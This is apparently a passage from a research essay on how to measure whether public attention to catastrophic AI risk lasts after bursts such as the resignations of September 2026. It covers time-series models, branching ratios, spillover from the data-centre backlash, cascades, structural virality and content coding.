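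The issue-attention cycle began as Downs's own impression, and *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) notes that he did not measure the salience of issues. The paper also finds that organisations' activity peaks either with public concern or immediately after it. A burst of attention that leaves new committees or agencies behind should therefore create them early.

Media hype is a narrower idea. In *Media hypes*, Vasterman (1995) used the term for news waves that gain their own momentum. Once journalists have a theme, such as violence in schools, they report small incidents they would previously have ignored. Officials respond, and their responses become news too. In 1994, British and Dutch newspapers reported an outbreak of a "flesh-eating virus" after a few bacterial infections in one region. The cases turned out to involve different strains, so there was no outbreak. Vasterman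 distinguished these short-term hypes from structural waves of publicity, which reflect a change in what a society regards as a problem. Attention should fall back after a hype but settle at a higher level after a structural wave.

In the introduction to his edited book *From Media Hype to Twitter Storm* (2018), Vasterman discusses how hard it is to show that coverage is excessive without an independent measure of the problem. Kepplinger and Habermeier had such a measure for earthquakes and traffic accidents, and found that newspapers reported many more similar events after a prominent one. No comparable measure exists for a catastrophe that has not occurred. Vasterman now prefers to treat hype as a way of working that newsrooms switch into, whether or not the underlying problem is serious.

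In 2014 the political scientists Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave introduced the "media storm", a concept that doesn't require judging whether coverage is excessive. A media storm is an explosive increase in coverage of one item that takes up a substantial share of all news for a time. UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?*, an article about Boydstun's later work, gives a minimum duration of one week. The definition doesn't specify the level of coverage afterwards. However, Vasterman reports that Boydstun and colleagues link storms to punctuated equilibrium, a theory of politics in which short bursts of activity interrupt long stable periods and leave people discussing an issue in new terms. Under that theory, at least some storms would produce a lasting change.

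*When it Rains, it Pours* (2023), by Litterer, Jurgens and Card, lists a lower threshold for what counts as news among the main explanations for media storms. Hellmeier, Weidmann and Rød similarly argue that widely covered protests make editors more willing to report later ones, but only temporarily. If that also holds for resignations from AI companies, a minor departure in October 2026 would have received more coverage than the same departure in June. The extra coverage would then be part of the spike, even though it was about a new event.

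### How long spikes usually last

News spikes are typically short. In a chapter of Vasterman's book, Geiß analysed how five newspapers covered 82 issues during 2006. In the median issue, spikes lasted ten days and added about 30 reports to routine coverage, which still made up 87 percent of the total. Geiß found that the size of an issue's spikes was largely separate from its baseline. The number of articles per year correlated at 0.96 with the baseline dimension and 0.07 with the spike-strength dimension. Elections and the football World Cup had some of the strongest spikes, while corporate finances and the labour market had some of the highest baselines.

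In *News waves in a changing media landscape 1950-2014*, van Atteveldt, Ruigrok and colleagues (2018) searched about four million articles from the Dutch newspaper De Telegraaf for news waves, periods in which a topic received attention at least three standard deviations above its average. They found that waves typically have a small lead-up, a sharp peak and a slow decline. Because they built a new set of topics for each year, their method finds spikes well but can't show whether a topic's baseline rose from one year to the next. Anyone using it to study AI risk would need to keep the same topics across all years.

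### A model with a step, a slope and a decay

An interrupted time-series model estimates what a series would have done without an event and attributes the difference to the event. For weekly counts with a single event, it can take this form:

before the event: attention = a + b × t

after the event: attention = a + b × t + S + c × k + H × dᵏ

Here t is the number of weeks since the series began, and k is the number of weeks since the event. The coefficients have these meanings:

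- a is the level at the start of the series.
- b is the weekly growth that was already under way.
- S is the lasting step, the amount by which the baseline jumps and stays up.
- c is the change in slope. If it is positive, attention grows faster each week than it did before.
- H is the height of the temporary spike.
- d is the share of the spike that survives from one week to the next, between 0 and 1.

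The half-life is the time the temporary part takes to fall by half, and equals ln(0.5) ÷ ln(d). It is one week if d is 0.5 and about two weeks if d is 0.7. Evidence of a lasting rise comes from S and c, not from H, which can be very large even when both are zero.

Suppose two subjects each receive a steady 100 articles a week. An event pushes coverage of the first to a peak of 2,000 articles a week and raises its baseline to 110. Another event pushes coverage of the second to a peak of only 300, but raises its baseline to 200. Both spikes have a half-life of one week.

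| Weeks after the event | Twentyfold spike, baseline up 10 percent | Threefold spike, baseline doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 2,000 | 300 |
| 1 | 1,055 | 250 |
| 2 | 583 | 225 |
| 4 | 228 | 206 |
| 8 | 117 | 200 |
| 12 | 110 | 200 |

After four weeks, the subject with the twentyfold spike still gets more coverage than the one with the threefold spike, so a researcher who stopped there would wrongly pick it as the lasting change. Over a full year, the twentyfold spike adds about 4,300 articles and the threefold spike about 5,400.

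Small lasting rises are hard to detect. If the weekly count usually varies by about 30 articles around its average, a year of data before the event and 12 weeks after it give a standard error of almost 10 articles for the change in baseline. A rise of 10 articles would be indistinguishable from chance, while a rise of 100 would be obvious. Cutting the standard error to 5 would take about 117 weeks of data after the event. In practice it would take longer, because neighbouring weeks tend to be similar and so provide less information than independent ones.

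### What the shape of a burst reveals

The model above measures how much attention remains but not how the burst arose. *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function* (Crane and Sornette, 2008) describes a way to separate bursts caused by an outside shock from those that grow by word of mouth. In its examples from Google, searches for "tsunami" jumped after the disaster of December 2004 and then declined slowly, while searches for "Harry Potter movie" built up before the release and fell at about the same pace.

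Their main data are the view counts of nearly 5 million YouTube videos over eight months. About 90 percent of the videos had little activity or fluctuated at random. The other 10 percent, around 500,000, had bursts after which daily views fell in proportion to 1 ÷ tᵖ, where t is the time since the peak. A larger exponent p means a faster decline. Crane and Sornette found three typical values:

| Origin of the burst | Before the peak | Exponent p | Views on day 30 as a share of day 1 |
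|---|---|---|---|
| Outside shock that few viewers pass on | Almost no growth | 1.4 | 0.9 percent |
| Outside shock that many viewers pass on | Almost no growth | 0.6 | 13 percent |
| Word of mouth | Marked growth | 0.2 | 51 percent |

The last column follows from the exponents. A burst's rise therefore indicates where it came from, and its decline how readily people passed it on.

In their theory, all three exponents depend on one number, θ, which describes how long people wait between hearing of a video and watching it. The predicted values are 1 + θ, 1 − θ and 1 − 2θ. Setting θ to 0.4 reproduces 1.4, 0.6 and 0.2, which is a demanding test because one number has to fit three results. Part of the evidence is weaker, because Crane and Sornette first sorted the videos by the share of all views that fell on the busiest day, and a video that fades quickly will have a large share on that day.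 But they also grouped videos by speed of decline alone, and found that the slowly declining ones had grown much more before their peak.

They call the three kinds "junk", "quality" and "viral" videos, and concede that these labels are arguably subjective. The labels would be misleading for a public debate, because a slow decline in attention shows only that people keep passing something on, and they can do that with a frightening rumour as well as a careful argument.

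A slow decline can also look like a lasting step. In an invented example, a subject has a constant baseline of 100 articles a week, and a burst still adds 1,900 articles one week after its peak. If the burst declines as a power law with an exponent of 0.6, it adds 428 articles in week 12 and 177 in week 52. The model in the previous section has the spike losing a constant share every week, so fitting it would count much of this slow decline as part of S, the lasting step. A researcher should fit both kinds of decline and trust a lasting step only if it appears under both.

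### The branching ratio

Crane and Sornette base their theory on a Hawkes process, a model in which each event raises the chance of further events for a while. Seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Applied to posts, it reads:

posts expected now = posts prompted from outside + posts triggered by earlier posts

Each post contributes less to the last term as it ages. The branching ratio, n, is the average number of further posts that each post triggers directly. If n is below 1, each post prompted from outside leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − n) posts in total, counting itself. That makes 2 posts when n is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 200 when it is 0.995. If n is 1 or above, the model sets no limit on growth, though in practice growth stops when people run out of interest or time.

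Small changes in n near 1 therefore have very large effects, which matters for explaining September 2026. Lambert compares earlier warnings about AI to matches struck on damp ground. In his account, the Hugging Face break-in and advances such as OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow had dried the ground by September. Crane and Sornette similarly call a network "ripe" when n is close to 1. A rise in n from 0.5 to 0.995 could produce the hundredfold difference in views between Sharma's post and Coxon's, even if both started with the same audience.

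Lambert's explanation can be tested, because a riper network should also produce a slower decline. If Coxon's post faded as fast as Sharma's, a larger initial push, for instance from the Wall Street Journal exclusive or X's ranking system, would be the better explanation. The test requires daily view counts for both posts.

Even if attention declines slowly in the first weeks, it may fall faster later. *Endogenous versus Exogenous Origins of Crises* explains that when n is somewhat below 1, attention falls slowly at first, with exponent 1 − θ, and then faster, with exponent 1 + θ. Researchers also tend to overestimate n when they leave out outside events. If three newspapers publish separate investigations in one week, a model that doesn't include them will treat the resulting posts as replies to one another. Ranking systems cause a similar problem. Crane and Sornette could treat a video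 featured by YouTube as an outside shock, but X promotes posts partly because users have already reacted to them, so this promotion is neither fully external nor purely word of mouth.

### Applying the tests to AI risk

News reports about September mostly give running totals for individual posts, which can show roughly how fast a post faded but provide no baseline. Coxon's post appeared on 8 September. Its successive totals imply that it gained about 95 percent of its last reported views in a day and a half, and that it had reached half of them by 9 September at the latest. Crane and Sornette associate getting 80 percent or more of views on the busiest day with an outside shock that few people pass on, and Coxon's post must have come close to that share.

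The subject did not necessarily fade equally fast. X mostly shows posts while they are new, whereas people can find an old YouTube video through search. Attention also moved to other places, including Hubinger's post and hundreds of news articles. And the total may have grown after the last report, which would lower the early share.

The same rule gives the opposite result for the call to prohibit superintelligence. Only about 11 percent of the signatures it had by August 2026 came on the first day. If that was the busiest day, the low share would class the statement as a word-of-mouth burst, even though an organisation launched it on a chosen date with famous signers. The published totals also don't show whether the other 119,000 people signed within a few weeks, which would be a spike, or at a steady 400 a day, so a researcher needs the daily figures.

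The resignations weakly suggest that public interest did not rise steadily between bursts. By Lichtenberg's figures, Sharma's post in February 2026 drew about a sixth as many views as Leike's in May 2024. If the warnings of 2023 and 2025 had steadily raised interest, it should have drawn at least as many. But Leike held a more prominent position, and neither the view counts nor the messages are closely comparable, so I wouldn't put much weight on this.

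A proper test would use weekly or daily series that start before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and follow the same rules throughout:

| Series | What to collect | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| News | Weekly articles on catastrophic AI risk, and on AI overall, from a fixed list of outlets | Check by hand how many relevant articles the search misses in each year |
| Searches | Google's index for a fixed set of phrases | Download the whole period again whenever a new peak changes the scale |
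| Wikipedia | Daily views of a fixed group of articles | Follow articles that editors rename, merge or split |
| Television | Share of news airtime in which captions mention the risk | Keep the same channels and programmes |

For each series, four numbers would describe a burst: the median week in the year before it, the peak, the half-life, and the median week between six and twelve months afterwards. For the burst of September 2026, that last window runs from March to September 2027. As of early December 2026, only about 12 weeks have passed, which is long enough for a typical ten-day spike to end but too short to distinguish a lasting rise from a slow decline. It is therefore too early to claim either that September permanently raised attention or that interest has returned to normal for good.

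The burst of May 2023 is old enough to test, but coverage of AI as a whole had already grown about tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT's release. A model that extends this trend for another year will predict a further hundredfold increase. Actual coverage was bound to fall short of that, so the model would show a large drop after May 2023 even if articles about extinction had settled at three times their earlier level. It is better to treat ChatGPT's release as a separate event and to repeat the test on the share of AI coverage that is about extinction.

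### Overlapping events and changing words

Bursts of attention to AI risk rarely come one at a time. The pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the 22-word statement on extinction all fell within about ten weeks in 2023, so the baseline for each later event includes attention left over from the one before. The model can include a separate term for each event, but the events are too close together to estimate reliably how much attention each one drew. August 2026 is likewise a poor baseline for September, because articles about the Hugging Face break-in were still appearing.

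Researchers can't use timing to separate the effects of events that happen on the same day. Lambert points out that on the day Coxon resigned, Joe Rogan's popular podcast released an episode with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who warns about superintelligence. To divide the attention between the two events, a researcher would have to read a sample of articles and posts and record which event each one mentions. Some of the attention may also have come from other disputes, such as the one over data centres.

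A fixed search phrase can hide a rise in coverage when journalists change their vocabulary. Suppose the number of relevant articles grows from 100 to 150 a week, but journalists replace "existential risk" with newer phrases, and the share of articles that the search finds falls from 80 to 50 percent. The count then drops from 80 to 75, even though coverage has grown by half. It is safer to collect phrases from every period, search for all of them in all years, and check each year's results by hand.

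The opposite error, seeing a lasting rise where there is none, is just as likely. Vasterman observed that a news wave often introduces a new label, which journalists then apply to more and more kinds of incident. If newspapers come to describe every malfunctioning chatbot as "rogue AI", a search for that phrase will show a lasting rise even if articles about catastrophe are no more common than before.

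### Fifty years of environmental news

Climate change shows how long a lasting rise can take to become visible. Downs wrote about the environment because interest in it had just surged, and he wanted to know how long the interest would last. Holt and Barkemeyer (2012) later found in the same set of newspapers that coverage of climate change had gone through a series of attention cycles, while coverage of sustainable development, a closely related subject, had risen in jumps without returning to its earlier lows.

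Worldwide newspaper coverage of climate change peaked around the Copenhagen summit of December 2009, dropped sharply, and did not pass that peak until around the Glasgow summit of 2021. Someone looking at the data in 2012 could reasonably have called Copenhagen a spike and could not have foreseen the larger rise. Copenhagen may not have caused the later growth, since extreme weather, school strikes and new policies all came in between. Coverage of catastrophic AI risk may also fall and later reach a new high, or it may stay low, and a quiet year after September 2026 would not show which.

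### Why persistence is not enough

A debate can't deepen without some lasting attention. Answering an objection, examining the evidence independently and keeping an opinion for several months all take longer than a ten-day spike. But the baseline doesn't have to rise. A small group of people who keep reading and writing about the subject after a spike could deepen the debate even while total coverage falls.

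Attention can also last for reasons unrelated to the quality of the argument. Vasterman describes computer simulations by Annie Waldherr in which news waves arose even without organisations promoting an issue, but were longer and more frequent when such organisations took part. A well-funded campaign on either side could therefore keep AI risk in the news with the same few claims. Routine announcements can also sustain coverage. Corporate products had one of the highest baselines in Geiß's data, probably because companies keep launching them. If governments and AI companies begin to issue regular statements about catastrophic risk, newspapers may report on it every week for years while repeating the same brief claims about extinction.

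## Telling growth of this debate from spillover and copying

Coverage of catastrophic AI risk can rise, and even stay high, without anybody thinking harder about the risk. One possible cause is spillover, in which attention to one subject raises attention to another. For example, people who are angry about their electricity bills may become more willing to share any bad news about AI companies, including warnings of extinction. Another is copying, in which many people repeat a single source.

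### The backlash against data centres

The most likely source of spillover in 2026 is opposition to data centres, the server buildings where AI companies train and run their models. Lichtenberg offers it as one explanation for the reaction to Coxon's resignation. When Hinton left Google in 2023, there was no public backlash to help his warning spread, but by the time Coxon resigned, the public had already turned against data centres.

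Opposition to local data centres grew quickly. The research service Heatmap Pro asked registered voters four times, in the same words, whether they would support or oppose a data centre near where they live. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) gives all four results. Other pollsters found a similar trend with different questions. Change Research (2026) asked voters about their local area, Politico's *Poll* (2026) asked about sites within three miles of home, and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) allowed a neutral answer, which a quarter of respondents chose.

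| Pollster | Share opposed to a data centre nearby |
|---|---|
| Change Research | 26% (March 2025), 52% (December 2025), 65% (April 2026) |
| Heatmap Pro | 42% (August 2025), 51% (February 2026), 70% (May), 75% (August) |
| Annenberg | 49% (February–March 2026), 61% (June–July) |
| Politico | 28% (January 2026), 50% (October) |

Only figures in the same row are comparable. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, published on 23 November, therefore doesn't show that opposition has fallen from the 75 percent Heatmap Pro reported in August.

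Lichtenberg dates the turn in opinion to February and March 2026, citing Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup. That would be almost the same time as Sharma's little-noticed resignation. The date is less certain than he suggests. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a March 2026 survey, the first in which Gallup asked about data centres, so it could not have detected a change. Change Research had already found a majority opposed in December 2025. Still, most of the rise clearly came before September 2026, so Coxon's post did not cause it. The backlash may have amplified the reaction to Coxon, or a wider dislike of AI companies may have contributed to both.

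### What opponents object to

If people oppose data centres because of water and noise, their opposition has little to do with extinction. In a follow-up Gallup survey, half of opponents mentioned resource use, with 18 percent naming water and 18 percent energy. Another 16 percent mentioned pollution. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life and a similar share mentioned costs, while concerns about AI itself made up most of the remainder. In the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a University of Virginia survey of 3,200 adults, opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment".

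The institute's later experiment points the other way. It compared opinions of data centres with opinions of warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities, but treat a proposed data centre as a question about the whole AI industry. Both results could be right. Someone may sincerely cite water use as a reason to oppose a data centre and yet not object to a factory that uses a lot of water. Gallup found 71 percent opposed to a local data centre but only 53 percent opposed to a local nuclear plant, which suggests that opposition to data centres involves more than ordinary worries about large buildings.

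Change Research tested the connection more directly by leaving AI out of the question for some respondents. Nationally, 55 percent opposed building data centres when the question mentioned AI and 51 percent when it didn't. The differences were minimal for local sites. This is only modest evidence that AI is irrelevant to the opposition, because by April 2026 many people probably thought of AI even when the question didn't mention it.

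The Annenberg surveys are the best evidence against a broad spillover of opinion. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, but the share expecting AI to affect the country badly over ten years went from 42 to 39 percent, which is within the margin of error. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI held steady at 68 percent. People who used AI often were less pessimistic about its effect on the country, but about as opposed to local data centres as everyone else. So opposition to data centres and pessimism about AI moved separately, at least until the second survey ended on 19 July. But these questions did not measure worry about extinction, and people can pay more attention to a subject without changing their opinion of it.

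### Comparison topics

To separate growth in the risk debate from a general rise in interest in AI's harms, a researcher can compare catastrophic risk with other subjects. A good comparison topic would gain from anger at AI companies about as much as catastrophic risk does, but would not gain from a resignation over extinction. Copyright and deepfakes are reasonable candidates. The calculation is:

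growth specific to the risk debate = growth in risk coverage ÷ growth in comparison coverage

Suppose articles on catastrophic risk rise from 200 to 600 a month, while articles on the comparison topics, copyright and deepfakes, rise from 400 to 600 (invented figures). Risk coverage has tripled and comparison coverage has grown by a factor of 1.5, so the growth specific to the risk debate is 3 ÷ 1.5, or a doubling. Anger about data centres, or anything else that raised interest in AI's harms, could explain some or all of the remaining factor of 1.5.

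The method assumes that, without the event, the topics would have grown at the same rate. A researcher can check whether they did so in the year before the event and repeat the calculation with several comparison topics. If a story about extinction also prompts newspapers to run more articles on a comparison topic such as deepfakes, the calculation will understate how much the risk debate grew.

Comparing counties could miss the effect of data centres on interest in extinction. If data centres drive that interest, searches for extinction should rise most where companies plan to build, but a national backlash could raise them everywhere at once. Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026) reports that few opponents have a data centre nearby, and Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which living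 near an existing or planned one made little difference to people's views.

### Lagged regressions

A lagged regression tests whether coverage of one subject helps to predict later coverage of another. In its simplest form, with weekly counts:

risk coverage this week = a + b × risk coverage last week + c × data-centre coverage last week + e × other AI coverage last week

The coefficient b captures how much risk coverage sustains itself, and e captures general interest in AI. If c is clearly above zero, data-centre coverage predicts later risk coverage beyond what the other two terms explain. For example, if b is 0.5, c is 0.1 and newspapers publish 100 extra articles on data centres in one week, the model predicts 10 extra articles on catastrophic risk the next week, 5 the week after and 20 in total. A second regression with the two subjects swapped tests for spillover from risk coverage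 to data-centre coverage.

A positive c shows that one series helps predict the other, but does not prove causation. If newspapers treat an incident first as a story about infrastructure and a week later as a story about safety, c would be positive even if neither set of articles influenced the other. Two series that both grow for unrelated reasons will also appear connected, so modeling week-to-week changes is safer than modeling levels. Weekly data miss any spillover that happens within a day or two, which is how fast news about AI usually travels.

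The equation also doesn't test Lichtenberg's explanation. He claims that the backlash made the public more responsive to a warning, not that articles on data centres led to articles on extinction. Testing this requires adding a term that multiplies the size of a triggering event by the level of the backlash at the time. Estimating that term would take dozens of comparable events, and there have been only a few prominent resignations. Anything that grew between 2023 and 2026, such as the number of people who use AI at work, would explain the resignations' rising impact about as well as data centres do.

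### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Spillover can also be negative. In 2023 critics argued that warnings of extinction were drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* discusses the best-known version, an editorial in Nature that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics were right, the extinction debate would grow partly by taking attention from other debates about AI.

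Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants from the US. The second, in May, had 1,500 each from the US and the UK, and the third, in June, had 4,800 from the US. Each group saw five headlines with opening sentences on one subject (extinction, present harms or AI's benefits), except a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

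The extinction headlines did raise concern about extinction. On a five-point scale, they increased ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on ratings of present harms were smaller and less consistent:

| Rating of present harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (P below 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
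| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |

The P values allow for the 69 hypotheses across the three studies. Only the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact supports the critics, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger third study did not reproduce it. That study's unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall of 0.42 looks unlikely, though a very small one remains possible. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and more likely to cause them.

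*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. They show that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't make people care noticeably less about bias or job losses. But participants rated each risk separately, so they could rate every risk highly without choosing between them. An experiment on individual readers cannot show how editors divide limited newspaper space or how politicians divide limited legislative time. Months of coverage may also affect readers differently from a single exposure.

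Attention is finite, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it. This makes the objection stronger, but it doesn't follow that present harms lose attention. Attention to extinction might be drawn from subjects unrelated to AI, or it might make people look more closely at everything AI does.

Trends in 2023 fit the second possibility better than the critics' prediction. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October after months of publicity about extinction, still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. The foundation's annual support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also focuses on present harms, rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. But at the AI Safety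 Summit in Britain in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risks concerned subjects related to existential risk.

Search data are similarly mixed. In a regression that controls for general interest in AI, search interest in existential risk has no detectable relationship with interest in ten of 14 people, organisations and topics associated with present harms. The relationship is positive for two, including the Algorithmic Justice League, and negative for "AI ethics" and "copyright", although people search for copyright for many reasons besides AI.

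This evidence makes a large and immediate loss of attention implausible. It can't rule out a smaller one, because funding and interest might have grown even faster without the publicity about extinction. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so the grants of August 2023 may reflect priorities set before the spring. Some critics worried instead that climate change and pandemics would lose attention, which figures on AI organisations don't measure.

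### Cascades

Copying can spread a belief through a whole population even when everyone behaves sensibly. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, start from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an availability cascade, expressing a belief makes it more prominent in public discussion and therefore more plausible to others, who then express it too.

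Two processes usually drive such a cascade together. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject adopt a belief because others seem to hold it. In Kuran and Sunstein's hypothetical example, Ames says that a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but trusts Ames, Cotton is impressed that two people believe it, and by the time Entin hears the claim, all of Entin's friends agree. In a reputational cascade, people say what they think others want to hear. An official may endorse an alarming report to avoid seeming callous, despite knowing of data that cast doubt on it.

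In an informational cascade, people follow earlier endorsements over their own findings, so a hundred endorsements can contain no more evidence than the first two. Suppose a danger is as likely to be real as not, and anyone who investigates it reaches the right answer two times in three. The first two people investigate, and both announce that it is real. The third finds the opposite, but reasons that two findings outweigh one and joins them. Everyone afterwards faces the same choice and also joins, whatever they found.

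That evidence still counts. The probability that the first two people both say the danger is real is 4/9 if it is and 1/9 if it isn't. An observer who understands the process should therefore put the odds at 4 to 1 that the danger is real, whether there have been two endorsements or a thousand. Someone who discovers a cascade has reason to stop counting endorsements, but not to conclude that the claim is false. Kuran and Sunstein similarly note that campaigns can overcome public apathy about a neglected problem as well as spread a mistaken fear, and they don't consider it irrational to follow better-informed people.

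Many people may react independently to the same evidence, such as the Hugging Face break-in, so opinion can change suddenly without a cascade. To tell the difference, a researcher can record whether a post cites the incident or only other people's alarm. Anonymous surveys help detect reputational pressure. If employees of AI companies gave much higher or lower estimates of the risk anonymously than under their own names, some of their public statements would probably reflect what colleagues or employers wanted to hear.

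### The shape of sharing

A post can reach a million people because one famous account shares it, or because many ordinary users pass it from person to person. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, measure the difference by drawing a tree that links each person who shared an item to the person they got it from. Structural virality is the average distance between all pairs of people in the tree:

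structural virality = sum of the distances between all pairs ÷ number of pairs

Five accounts make ten pairs. If four of them share a post directly from the fifth, they form a star. The fifth account is one step from each of the others, and the remaining six pairs are two steps apart. The distances add up to 4 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 16, so the structural virality, which is the average distance between pairs, is 1.6. If each account instead shares the post from the one before, they form a chain, with four pairs one step apart, three pairs two steps, two pairs three steps and one pair four steps. These distances add up to 20, so the structural virality is 2.0.

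The gap between a star and a chain is small for five accounts but grows as the tree gets larger. For n accounts, a star has a structural virality of 2 − 2/n, which is always below 2, while a chain has (n + 1)/3. With 1,000 accounts, the star scores 1.998 and the chain about 334.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to about a billion cases in which somebody introduced a news story, video, picture or petition to Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012. They assumed that, of the accounts a user followed, the one that had posted the item most recently was the user's source. When users credited a source, it matched this assumption about 95 percent of the time. Only one item in 4,000 reached 100 or more users. Among pictures and videos with at least 10,000 shares, the median structural virality was below 3, so most had spread mainly through large broadcasts. Petitions scored between 7 and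 8. The correlation between size and structural virality was 0.2 for news and close to zero for videos, pictures and petitions.

A huge audience is therefore not evidence that people passed a warning on because it persuaded them. Goel and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between the structure of an item's spread and the shape of its growth over time. In their sample of cascades with up to 1,000 users, the most and least viral had almost indistinguishable growth curves. Researchers should therefore be cautious about inferring word of mouth from the way a burst of attention rises and decays.

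Anyone applying the measure to Coxon's post would need to know who shared it from whom. This is harder to work out now than in 2012, because X's ranking system shows people posts from accounts they don't follow. The measure can also mislead when a long chain of single shares joins two large broadcasts, because the score is high even though nearly everyone received the item from one of two accounts. Even a correct score measures only the route a post took, not the quality of its argument.

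### The effective number of independent sources

News articles rarely form a neat tree, but a researcher can usually trace each one to the post, report or interview it relies on. The effective number of independent sources then summarises how concentrated the coverage is:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

If 100 articles rely equally on five sources, each source has a share of 0.2, and the effective number of sources is 1 ÷ (5 × 0.2²) = 5. In a more realistic invented case, 80 of the articles trace back to one post, and the other 20 each have their own source. The squared shares add up to 0.8² + 20 × 0.01² = 0.642, so the effective number is about 1.6. For readers who come across the articles at random, coverage is hardly more varied than if it all came from one source.

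Without the 80 copies, the effective number would have been 20. Adding them cuts it to 1.6, even though the 20 independent articles are still there. A researcher should therefore also report the number of distinct sources, which here is 21. If volume rises while the number of distinct sources stays the same, the growth comes from copying. If the number of distinct sources rises while the effective number falls, there is more independent work, but one source dominates what people read.

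Tracing sources involves judgement. An article may start from a viral post and then interview three researchers who disagree with it, and assigning it entirely to the post would ignore most of the work. Each article can instead be divided equally among its sources, which would give the post a quarter of this one. Different sources can also repeat the same claim, so a high effective number of sources does not guarantee varied arguments.

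### Organised promotion

Organised promotion leaves traces in timing, wording and money. Accounts that repeatedly share the same links within seconds of one another, or publish long identical passages without crediting anyone, are probably coordinated. Researchers need a comparison here too, because people can post the same words at the same time without coordinating, as football supporters do within seconds of a goal. Grant databases, sponsorship disclosures and some platforms' advertising archives can show who paid for a campaign. Several detailed articles that appear within minutes of an announcement suggest that journalists had the story in advance, as the Wall Street Journal did with Coxon's.

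One-sided participation is weaker evidence. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that 90 percent of public comments on data centres at hundreds of local government meetings were negative, a larger share than any of the polls found. Campaign groups may have brought people to the meetings, but opponents of a project also have more reason to attend than people who mildly favour it.

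Promotion can resemble spillover. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If campaigners worried about extinction act on this argument, they will promote stories about those subjects instead. In a regression, coverage of jobs might then predict later coverage of extinction because the same organisations had planned both.

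Evidence of promotion does not show whether the speaker is sincere. Kuran and Sunstein call people who set out to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs", and note that their motives can be selfish, altruistic or both. Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone has good reason to seek publicity, and so does someone who wants to sell a book. Better evidence of sincerity would be that people say the same things in private, and say them in public even when doing so harms their own interests.

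## Coding the arguments people make

Tracing articles to their sources shows how many people contributed to a debate, but somebody has to read the articles to find out whether those people gave reasons. Content analysis turns this reading into counts. Researchers write rules for sorting texts into categories, several people apply the rules separately, and the researchers check whether the results match.

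### Sampling, units and training

The number of texts to read depends on the size of the change a researcher hopes to detect. If the share of articles that give a reason for the risk rose from 20 to 40 percent, a random sample of about 80 articles from each period would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a rise from 20 to 25 percent would take about 1,100 articles from each period. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) coded every article instead of sampling, because only 208 articles from three US newspapers met their criteria for the year they studied.

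The coding unit is the piece of text that receives a code, such as a paragraph or a whole article. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, kept only the text within two sentences of a search term such as "artificial intelligence", which reduced newspaper articles from an average of 789 words to 84. This works well for finding which subjects people connect with AI, but a coder looking for reasons would miss a mechanism explained three paragraphs later. The whole article is a better unit for arguments. Long articles have more room for reasons, though, so a researcher should record the word count and compare articles of similar length.

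A codebook can start from the texts or from an existing list. In *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), two researchers took the first approach. They read 100 news articles without a prepared list and looked in each for its definition of the problem, the cause it presented, its moral judgement and the remedy it recommended. For arguments about AI risk, it is quicker to start from one of the several lists philosophers have already published and add any arguments it lacks.

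Coders practise on articles outside the sample, discuss their disagreements, and revise the rules. They then separately code the same set of articles to measure their agreement. Shuffling the articles and hiding their dates helps. Coders often become stricter or more lenient over several weeks, and if they read the articles in date order, that drift would look like a change in the debate.

### Krippendorff's alpha

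The percentage of articles on which coders agree is a misleading measure of agreement. If almost no article explains a mechanism, two coders can agree nearly every time by always answering "no". Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if the coders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce.

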